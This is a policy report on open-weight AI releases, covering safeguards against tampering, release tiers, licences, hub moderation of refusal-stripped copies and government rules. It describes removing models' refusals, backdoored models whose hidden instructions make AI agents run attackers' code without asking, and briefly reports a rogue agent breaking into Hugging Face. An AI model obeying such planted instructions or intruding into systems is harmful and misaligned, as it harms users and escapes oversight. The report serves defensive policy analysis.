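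This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Stephen Casper worked on all four publications. He led the survey, was one of two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, contributed to *TamperBench* and was a lead writer of the Singapore priorities. The experiments by Rathi and Radford are more useful as confirmation because a separate team, using a different subject and a different kind of filter, also found that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge.

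Casper and colleagues also explain why progress may stay slow. A company that develops a durable safeguard pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to the public, and a researcher may spend months on a defence that somebody breaks soon after publication. Stability AI's experience suggests another reason. Users complained after the company introduced its filter, and it apparently dropped the filter.

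### What a developer can claim

A developer can fairly claim that a safeguard makes a particular kind of misuse slower or more expensive. To support the claim, the developer should state which ability it tried to limit, what kinds of tampering it tested, how much of each the model withstood, and who did the testing. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, can say that their models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on a specific set of biology texts. They do not say that nobody could teach the models dangerous biology, and they warn that a different attack might succeed.

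The extra work of removing a safeguard also protects people only until one skilled producer does it and uploads the result. Still, a month's delay gives defenders some time to prepare. And if few producers have the skill or interest, the copy may never become common. Hardly anyone, for example, taught Stable Diffusion 2.x to make sexual images.

The developer should run its worst-case tests on the protected model, with the safeguard under attack, and use the results to decide how to release it. If the model would be unacceptably dangerous once the safeguard fails, delaying misuse by a few weeks does not justify publishing the weights. The evidence can support a claim that safeguards make misuse harder for some models and some harms, but researchers have not yet tested any open-weight model for which it supports a claim that safeguards prevent misuse.

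## Choosing how to release the weights

Safeguards inside the weights can slow misuse but cannot prevent it, so a developer's most reliable control is deciding who receives the weights and when. The UK AI Security Institute describes the choice as a continuum from fully closed to fully open. The table lists eight options, starting with the most restrictive. A developer can combine them, for example by publishing a small model and offering a larger one only through hosted access.

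| Option | What it prevents | Who bears the cost | Research, competition, privacy and independence | Effect of one leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All outside use | Everyone who would have used the model | No benefits | Defeats it, but only a thief or an insider could leak one |
| Hosted access only | Changes to the weights, and any misuse the provider notices and stops | Users with confidential data or unusual needs | Researchers see only answers; users depend on the provider | Defeats it, but only a thief or an insider could leak one |
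| Weights for vetted partners | Public copying, as long as every partner keeps the file secure | Everyone not chosen, and partners who must guard the file | Large benefits for a few organisations | Defeats it |
| Hosted access first, weights later | Misuse of private copies during the delay | Users who need the weights now | Full benefits, but later | Ends the delay early |
| Smaller versions only | Public copying of the strongest abilities | Users who need the strongest model | Most benefits, at a lower level of ability | No effect, unless the large model leaks |
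| Download after an identity check | Anonymous downloads from the developer | People without an institution behind them, and whoever runs the checks | Most benefits for approved users, who give up anonymity | Defeats it |
| Download under a restrictive licence | Forbidden uses by companies that obey the terms | Law-abiding users | Most benefits, though some terms limit competitors | Defeats it in practice, because copies circulate without the terms |
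| Unrestricted download | Nothing | The public, if someone misuses the model | Full benefits | No control left to defeat |

Weights are much more likely to leak when people can download them after an identity check than when the provider hosts the model. To steal a hosted model's weights, someone has to break into the provider's computers or get help from inside the company. With identity-checked downloads, hundreds or thousands of people may hold the file, and any one of them can leak it by uploading it.

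Others can also copy a hosted model's abilities without getting its weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that researchers have copied models through public interfaces, for instance by training another model on the original model's answers.

### What people lose when weights stay closed

Even supporters of tighter control accept that keeping weights closed has drawbacks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue against publishing the most capable models. But they also say that open weights improve privacy, make models easier to adapt, let others repeat research, allow independent audits and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

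Google's *Gemma 4* gives two examples of projects that used its open-weight Gemma models, which are less capable than its closed Gemini models. The research institute INSAIT used Gemma to build a model that works primarily in Bulgarian, and Google worked with Yale University on one for finding new approaches to cancer therapy. Google has an interest in promoting such projects, but they suggest that some important benefits don't require the strongest model.

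Independence from a few providers matters most when access suddenly ends. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported concerns about the reliability of American AI services. Open-weight models can also help security teams. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Hugging Face said it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

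Nobody has a good estimate of the monetary value of these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national economies, but it notes that few studies have looked specifically at open-weight models. So an official who restricts a release can't easily compare the economic loss with the reduction in risk.

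### Hosted access, trusted partners and smaller models

A hosted provider can give different customers different versions of a model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The Standard describes Mythos 5 as the same model without its cybersecurity safeguards. A developer who publishes weights can't restrict a version without refusals to vetted users, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

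The main drawback for researchers is that they cannot examine or change the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, controlled environments where outsiders can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox's usefulness depends on what it allows, since a researcher who can only send requests learns little more than an ordinary customer.

Hosted access can also be the first stage of an open release. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and finally releasing the weights once the developer better understands the model's safety. Z.ai followed a short version of this plan with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access while it delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

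During a hosted stage, the developer can correct mistakes and see how people try to misuse the model. But the stage reaches only people willing to use a monitored service, and it does not show what a copy without refusals could do, so the developer still needs worst-case tests before publishing the weights.

Giving weights to vetted partners suits organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere, such as a power company checking its control software. Identity checks extend this access to more people. Özcan and colleagues compare these identity checks with those at dbGaP and UK Biobank, research databases that give approved scientists access to genetic and health data under security rules.

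The comparison works best for a small group of researchers who would lose their access, and perhaps their reputation, if they broke the rules, and less well for a popular model with a hundred thousand downloaders. The UK AI Security Institute suggests tracing models with hidden marks in the weights. If each recipient's copy had a different mark, a developer might be able to identify who leaked a copy, though a skilled person could remove the mark.

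Publishing only smaller versions is less vulnerable to leaks, because the developer never hands out the strongest model. But a small model can still be very capable. Google says the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 ranked third among open models on a popular leaderboard when it came out. Developers therefore need to run worst-case tests on the smaller versions too.

### What licences can do

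Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the Gemma models it released before Gemma 4 and apply to anyone who uses, changes or shares one, wherever they got it. People who pass on a copy must include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement, supply the full terms and mark any files they changed. If someone breaks the terms, Google can end its agreement with them, and they must then delete every copy.

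Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which is part of these terms, forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". The clause is clearly meant to cover removing refusals, though a lawyer might dispute whether a trained refusal counts as a filter. 10a Labs found that producers have still published many altered copies of these models.

Google is the obvious party to enforce the terms, but its case depends on whom it pursues:

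- **A producer** who downloaded the model from Google, accepted the terms and published an altered copy is the clearest target.
- **A redistributor** who took the altered file from the producer's page may never have dealt with Google.
- **A user** of an application built on that file may not even know that it runs on Gemma.

Google's terms are meant to cover all three. Henderson and Lemley argue that such terms can bind, at most, people who deal with the company. They also doubt that model weights qualify for copyright, on which a licence normally depends. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites a further argument that, under the responsible-use licences common in AI, the developer cannot sue people who got the model from someone else, and those who passed it on have no duty to sue them.

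Enforcing the license also faces practical obstacles. The Gemma terms require disputes to be heard in courts in Santa Clara County, California, but the person who removes a model's refusals may live abroad and upload the copy under a false name. Google would first have to identify that person.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, despite obvious test cases. Stable Diffusion's terms, for example, prohibit making fake sexual images of real people, but many users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The suit was brought under California business law, so it did not depend on the developer's licence.

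A developer can still get results without going to court, as Meta did with its legal notice about altered Llama models. A notice works best against people who are easy to find and have something to lose.

The developers of most popular models lack even this much leverage. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

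A usage policy may have little legal force if the licence does not include it. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a web page merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards and licences do not mention it, and the licences grant broad rights to use and change the models.

Google has also loosened its terms. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, saying it had listened to developers' feedback. The older Gemma terms do not apply to Gemma 4, so a producer who removes its refusals does not break them.

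Restrictive licences can still influence companies that have lawyers and customers. A bank will probably read the terms and follow them. A developer can reasonably use a licence to discourage irresponsible products, but should not count it as protection against fraudsters or anonymous producers.

### What the delay of Claude Mythos Preview achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered existing safeguards too weak for a general release, so it gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations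 in over 15 countries.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could have let an attacker crash many of the computers running it. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

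Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more fixes, but some maintainers had already asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

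The head start lasted less than five months. In early September, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's published figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then and had marked 202 as fixed. Later that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had reached malicious users. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still clearly worse than the newer Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks.

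By November, findings had grown to 37,966, but the number marked fixed had risen to only 217. The 217 seems to cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software, and Anthropic warned in May that it was probably missing some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws, so Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, is too harsh in presenting that number as the result of the whole project.

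There is less work left to do than the number of findings suggests, because many were unconfirmed or had not yet reached a maintainer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe security flaws.

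The delay led to some valuable repairs, but finding flaws was much faster than checking and fixing them. Businesses with their own programmers did better, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. A developer who delays a release to protect the public should therefore help pay for repairs, especially in software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic had begun to support this work through a partnership with an open-source security foundation.

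The success of Opus 4.7 also makes it unclear how much of the benefit required Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it. Z.ai objects that limiting access leaves out small security teams and open-source developers, who also need to defend themselves. Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented, so its value is uncertain.

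### A proposal for release in tiers

At present each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to publish. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, propose common standards that would match the form of release to the risk:

- Most models could still have open weights.
- If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it.
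- Other researchers could work with such a model in a sandbox, without receiving the weights.
- If no form of release is safe, the developer would not release the model.

Under the proposal, models that cross a safety threshold get stricter treatment, but the proposal does not define the threshold. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Until they do, a developer cannot tell from its test results which tier its model belongs in.

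Toh and Jain are more specific about how to combine different kinds of evidence. They would rate a model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its ability to act without supervision, the harm possible in the field where people use it, and a combination of its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = the highest of the four ratings

A model that is harmless in three respects and dangerous in the fourth would therefore go in the strictest tier, where the public could not download it. This prevents a developer from offsetting a serious danger with low risk in the other respects. But Toh and Jain also leave others to set the exact boundaries.

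Toh and Jain discuss three candidates for setting standards for releasing weights. Developers can act quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators have legal authority but tend to be slow and rely on crude measures. Toh and Jain prefer the third candidate, an independent body that certifies models using published tests. Such a body would need expert staff and access to unreleased models, and it would have to resist pressure from companies and governments that want their own models to pass.

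A second objection is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without publishing comparable safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Anthropic identified a possible weapons risk in its hosted model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so its higher scores do not prove that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous.

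An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on better defences. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to stop it. The two positions can be reconciled, because a delay gives governments and companies time to improve their defences.

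### An invented example

Suppose a developer has finished a model with 400 billion weights and tested a version trained for misuse. That version scores no higher in biology than existing open-weight models, but in cybersecurity it completes a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. After the same training, the best existing open-weight model succeeds in one out of ten. The best hosted model succeeds in seven out of ten. Before testing, the developer had decided not to publish any model that succeeded in more than three out of ten.

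The developer should rule out an unrestricted download, because the model's ordinary biology score does not make up for its cybersecurity score. The stronger hosted model does not change this, because its provider can watch for attacks and close accounts. A restrictive licence would do little to stop criminals, and an identity check would keep them out only until an approved user republished the file. Criminals can also rent the expensive server that the model needs.

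The developer then trains a smaller version, with 20 billion weights, for misuse in the same way and tests it. It succeeds in two of ten attempts, which is within the limit. Publishing this version would give clinics, universities and small companies much of what they want from open weights, at far lower risk.

For the large model, hosted access is the best starting point. The developer can block requests that look like attacks and give verified security firms more freedom. If outside testers easily get past these controls, the developer should first limit access to a small group of defenders, as Anthropic did. It might also give the weights to a few organisations that can't send their code to an outside service, provided they can keep the weights secure.

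The developer could review the decision after four months, since a competitor might publish a comparable model at about that time. GLM-5.2 trailed hosted models in cybersecurity by about four months, according to both the UK AI Security Institute and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government testing centre.

Before deciding whether to publish the weights at the end of the four months, the developer should check whether software companies and maintainers have fixed the serious flaws the model found, and whether defences have improved enough to justify a higher limit.

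If a rival publishes a model in the second month that is just as capable, cheap and easy to use, withholding the weights will no longer protect many people, and the developer will have a good case for publishing them. The case will be much weaker if the rival's model succeeds only four times in ten, because the developer's weights would still give attackers a substantial advantage.

The decision would also be different if the high score were in biology. Programmers can fix many software flaws within weeks, but developing a vaccine or introducing checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA usually takes much longer. A four-month delay would achieve less, so the developer would have more reason to keep the weights private indefinitely. It could also train a new model on data that excludes the hazardous biology. The evidence for this approach is much better in biology than in cybersecurity.

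## What a model hub can do about modified copies

A model hub can make the modified copies that people upload harder to find and download. This matters because most people who use a modified model get one that someone else made.

### A hub's options

| Option | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the copy | Researchers and security testers can get it easily | So can criminals |
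| Label it | Users know what they are downloading, and companies can block it | The label helps people who are looking for such models |
| Hide it from search and rankings | Fewer people come across it | A direct link still works |
| Require a login or identity check | The hub knows who downloaded it | One approved user can upload it elsewhere |
| Remove it after a report | The hub deals with clear violations at little cost | Nothing happens until somebody complains |
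| Search for such copies and remove them | The hub finds copies that nobody reported | The hub needs a reliable way to recognise them |
| Ban the account | All of the uploader's models disappear at once | Harmless models disappear too, and the person can open a new account |

Hugging Face already has several of these powers. According to ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, the hub's content policy allows it to remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) quotes a further penalty, "Unranking the Content", which presumably makes a model less prominent in search results and trending lists. The hub also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a gate in front of models unsuitable for general audiences.

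### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Under the policy, restricted content is "subject to immediate action". According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, this includes content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Other clauses forbid sexual content that involves minors or was made without explicit consent.

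None of these clauses mentions refusals. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for attacks. A modified model that its uploader presents as a general assistant therefore probably complies with the security clauses, even if it will write malware on request.

A different clause could cover many more altered copies. Before uploading anything, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face introduced this duty after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which can take action if the company does not enforce it. Removing a model's refusals without taking any other precaution increases this risk. On a strict reading, the clause would rule out many of the hub's refusal-ablated models, but Hugging Face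 does not seem to read it that way, since it still hosts thousands of them.

A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* also lets Hugging Face moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", with consent as "a core value". ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria and does not require notice. Hugging Face could therefore remove altered models without changing its policy, and without uploaders being able to tell in advance which ones. Uploaders could complain to the company afterwards or go to an outside dispute body.

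### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another open-weight model.

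The obvious difference between the two GLM-5.3 copies is how the uploader advertised them. A hub could reasonably decide which copies to remove on that basis, but Hugging Face did not do so consistently. Models that other uploaders marketed for offensive hacking were still available. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. That model seems to violate a ban on content that generates malicious code. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

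Critics think the hub should do more. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called models with their refusals removed "certainly problematic" because they give anyone nearly the best available abilities, whatever their intentions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of such models do not outweigh the risks (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

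The developer of the automated removal software replies that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The evidence from GitHub does not support the claim about research, since general chatbots are the most common application there. Woodward agrees, though, that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal activity, feels "a bit torn" and wants research into ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

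Hugging Face has its own reason to value models it can run without a provider's restrictions. According to a statement from NVIDIA in Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026), Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in because closed AI tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked its forensic work. This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for hosting altered copies, because the model in NVIDIA's account is the unmodified GLM-5.2.

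Woodward's distinction is the most useful one for a hub. A hub chooses whether to store modified copies for free, include them in search and rank them, even though it can't prevent people from removing refusals.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can read all of a post, but a model is harder to judge because it is partly content and partly a tool. An image model trained on photographs of one person contains that person's likeness in some sense, but its output depends on the user's request. A text model can write the same attack code for a thief and for a company testing its own defences. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that the risks of AI models need more in-depth analysis than those of static content.

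GitHub, which faces a similar problem, considers how an AI project is configured and marketed, among other factors, when it checks whether the project breaks its rules on sexual abuse or extremist material. For security tools, it assumes good intentions and restricts material with both harmful and legitimate uses only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

A model hub could adopt the same approach and judge a model by what its uploader promises rather than by everything it could do. Almost any good coding model can write some malicious code, but few uploaders advertise their models for writing ransomware. An uploader could respond by deleting the advertisement and keeping the file. The approach would still have some value, because people looking for a criminal tool would find it harder to tell which model to download.

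### How many copies would be left

A hub that knows which models it wants to remove still has to deal with their copies. The table uses counts from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs study, to show what would remain after different removals, before any re-uploads. The three largest redistributors made 4,205 of the compressed copies.

| What the hub deletes | Originals left | Compressed copies left |
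|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| One original | 3,470 | 8,164, including on average 2.4 copies of the deleted model |
| Every original | 0 | 8,164 |
| Everything from the three largest redistributors | 3,471 | 3,959 |
| Every original and everything from the three largest redistributors | 0 | 3,959 |

Deleting only the originals would achieve little, because most users want a compressed copy. Acting against three accounts would remove 52% of the copies, but other people could make new ones from the originals.

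The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4. A hub can completely remove a model that nobody has copied by deleting it, but deleting the altered Mistral model that a commercial service commissioned would leave 73 copies. The most popular models are therefore likely to be the hardest to remove.

The 52% figure also counts copies rather than models. Suppose a model has four copies, one from each of the three largest redistributors and one from a hobbyist. Deleting the three accounts' uploads would remove 75% of its copies, but anyone could still download it. A second model whose only copy came from the largest redistributor would lose its compressed version. 10a Labs does not report how many models are in each group, so readers cannot calculate how many would become unavailable.

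Banning an account can also remove many other models. The third-largest redistributor had more than 26,000 models, but only 364 of its uploads were in the 10a Labs count of uncensored copies. Closing the account would delete roughly 70 other models for every uncensored copy. Deleting the 364 copies and leaving the account open would make more sense.

The second-largest redistributor's account is already gone, although the study does not report who removed it. Losing its 936 copies would have left 7,228 if nothing else had changed. A follow-up count could show whether other people replaced the lost copies, which would be better evidence about the effect of removal than a calculation.

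A hub can improve these results by treating a model and its copies as a group. Many pages on Hugging Face name the model that a copy came from, so the hub could use those links to find the copies when it removes an original. But people who expect a removal can leave that information out, and copies on Ollama or a Chinese hub would remain either way.

### What happened after Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image and video models, announced that it would ban models made to recreate real people. Many users had made sexual images with these models, and Civitai's payment processors did not want to be associated with the images. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

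Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. They moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, some with batch-upload software. The new pages had generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed what each file was and where to download it.

A journalist found the files by entering researchers' records of the deleted models into that website. The records included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that identifies it. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find exact copies, even if they had been renamed. This method fails if someone changes the file even slightly, as quantization does, so it would miss most compressed copies of a text model.

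Hugging Face mainly removed content that other people reported. In July 2025, Transformer sent the company a list of models for making deepfake porn, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face took down some of them but did not ban the main uploaders. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify forbidden content and asked people to report it. In June 2026, Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that the hub still hosted many similar tools. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

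The move to Hugging Face shows how easily models banned from one hub can move to another, but Civitai's ban probably still stopped some casual users, while organised users kept their access. The 5,000 models were only about a tenth of those Civitai deleted, though the archivists were still adding more, and people had to know about the separate website to find them.

These files are an imperfect comparison for modified text models. Most were small add-ons that make an image model depict a particular person, and many had an obvious sexual purpose. If Hugging Face struggled to remove those, it would struggle more to remove text models that have many lawful uses. But volunteers would have more trouble archiving thousands of large text models, because each takes more storage than an add-on.

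### Tools that people use on the hub

A hub has much more control when people use a model on its website instead of downloading it. Hugging Face offers this through Spaces, web pages where visitors can try AI applications. As on any hosted service, software around the model can check requests and answers.

In 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tried to use nine image-editing Spaces to make the person in an AI-generated picture topless. Seven of the nine produced the image, IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports. The researchers also put up fake tools and recorded what visitors asked for. The tools received more than 1,000 requests in seven days, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were attempts to undress or sexualise someone, and 6.7% involved apparent minors.

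AI Forensics found that Hugging Face left safeguards to the people who built the Spaces, most of whom added none. AI Forensics recommended that the hub itself filter requests and check the resulting images. This would protect people from users who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves, but it would not affect models that have been downloaded. MLex reported that the European Commission was examining the findings.

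### Malware in modified models

Altered models can also be dangerous to the people who download them. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. 黃 describes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* how the attackers first published working models advertised as uncensored and waited for people to download them. On 26 November they changed the file that controls how a model formats a conversation.

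After users updated that file, two of the models began each answer with a command that looked like a technical fix. Pasting it into a computer started a program, hidden at the end of the model file, that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The other three models targeted AI agents, programs that can operate a computer by themselves. When certain words appeared in a conversation, hidden instructions told the agent to download and run the attackers' code without asking the user.

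Hugging Face removed all five repositories after a report, but people had already downloaded them 2,807 times. The number of victims is probably smaller, because the attack needed an updated file and then a further step by the user or an agent. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan could have missed others because it checked only for specific signs.

Uncensored models make good bait because users cannot get them from the original developer and have to trust whoever uploaded them. A model's popularity is not a reliable sign that its uploader can be trusted. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated the download count, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers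 linked the fake to six other repositories, one of which was labelled uncensored.

According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the hub has models scanned for malicious code and shows users the results before they download. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that the scanner missed, apparently for more than eight months, because their files were packed in an unusual way and deliberately broken. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

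Other attackers rely on creating many pages. In late November 2026, they created at least 3,501 Spaces promoting malware disguised as game cheats. Hugging Face disabled the pages after security researchers reported them. The researchers thought the attackers had expected to lose the pages within days and would have replacements ready, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

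Users can avoid the November attack by never pasting a model's commands into their computer and by requiring approval before an agent runs anything. These precautions are sensible with any model from an unknown uploader, even one that passed a scan.

### Scanning files and judging behaviour

Scanning for malware is easier than checking for missing refusals. A scanner searches a file for code that should not be there, and almost nobody defends a model that steals passwords. A refusal-ablated model contains no such code, only the same kind of numbers as the original, so the hub has to run the model and read its answers to learn how it behaves.

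Hugging Face could probably afford to test the models that uploaders openly describe as uncensored. 10a Labs counted at most 1,077 new uploads a month in early 2026, including compressed copies. Sending each one 50 harmful requests would produce about 54,000 answers a month, which another model could grade. Very large models would be expensive to run, but most of these uploads are small. Testing all roughly three million models on the hub would be a much bigger job.

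The harder problem is deciding what test result should lead to removal, because ordinary models answer some harmful requests and modified ones still refuse some. If a hub removed every model that answered more than half of such requests, it would probably also remove unaltered base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. The hub could exempt them, but then it would be judging how a model was made as well as what it does.

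Behaviour tests can still help a hub decide where to look more closely. Since the danger of an altered copy depends mostly on the original's abilities, the hub could focus on copies of the few models whose worst-case tests gave worrying results. It could keep those copies out of its rankings, require a login to download them, and remove any that uploaders advertise for crime. Small altered models would need little more than an accurate label. This policy would leave most hobbyists alone and take far fewer moderators to apply consistently than a general ban.

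### What NVIDIA's purchase may change

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, for about $12.93 billion, has not yet closed. In the announcement, Huang promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and that users would not need NVIDIA's chips. He also said NVIDIA could help improve safety and the evaluation of models. The announcement does not mention altered copies or any change to the content policy.

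NVIDIA could easily pay for more moderators and for computers to test models. It might also be more sensitive to criticism than a smaller company, much as Civitai was to pressure from payment companies. A government worried about hacking tools on Hugging Face could raise the matter with one of the world's largest technology companies.

NVIDIA also has reasons to leave the rules as they are. It sells the chips people use to train and run open models, and it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. In its July statement, it acknowledged that people try to weaken the safeguards in open models, but said such risks "are not unique to open systems". If it removed many altered copies of other companies' models, those companies might suspect it of favouring its own. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing its removal rules and applying them to copies of its own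 models too.

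## What governments can require

Only a government can forbid a developer to publish a file, though a hub can delete it from its own servers. Governments can also regulate hubs, users, people who modify models, and companies that rent out computers or sell hosted access. Most of these rules become less effective once anyone can download the weights.

| Who the rule binds | Example of a rule | What it can do once the weights are public |
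|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model before release | Nothing about that model, though it can affect the next one |
| Person who modifies a model | Label and document the altered version | Influence people who publish under their own names |
| Hub | Remove a listed model and its copies | Make the copies harder to find |
| Company that rents out computers or sells hosted access | Check who its customers are | Make it harder to run the largest models anonymously |
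| User | Stop using certain models | Change what law-abiding organisations use |

### Developers in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" and keep watching for unacceptable risks. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency based its recommendation on marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that open weights create. NTIA also noted that developers who published weights did not always publish those of their most advanced models.

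Open models were further behind at that time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, compared with about four months in 2026. The advice was reasonable for 2024 models but is weak support for leaving today's models alone.

The White House still opposed restrictions a year later. In August 2025 its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States was against export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported.

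The government became more interested in testing after Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Companies could submit their models for review before release.

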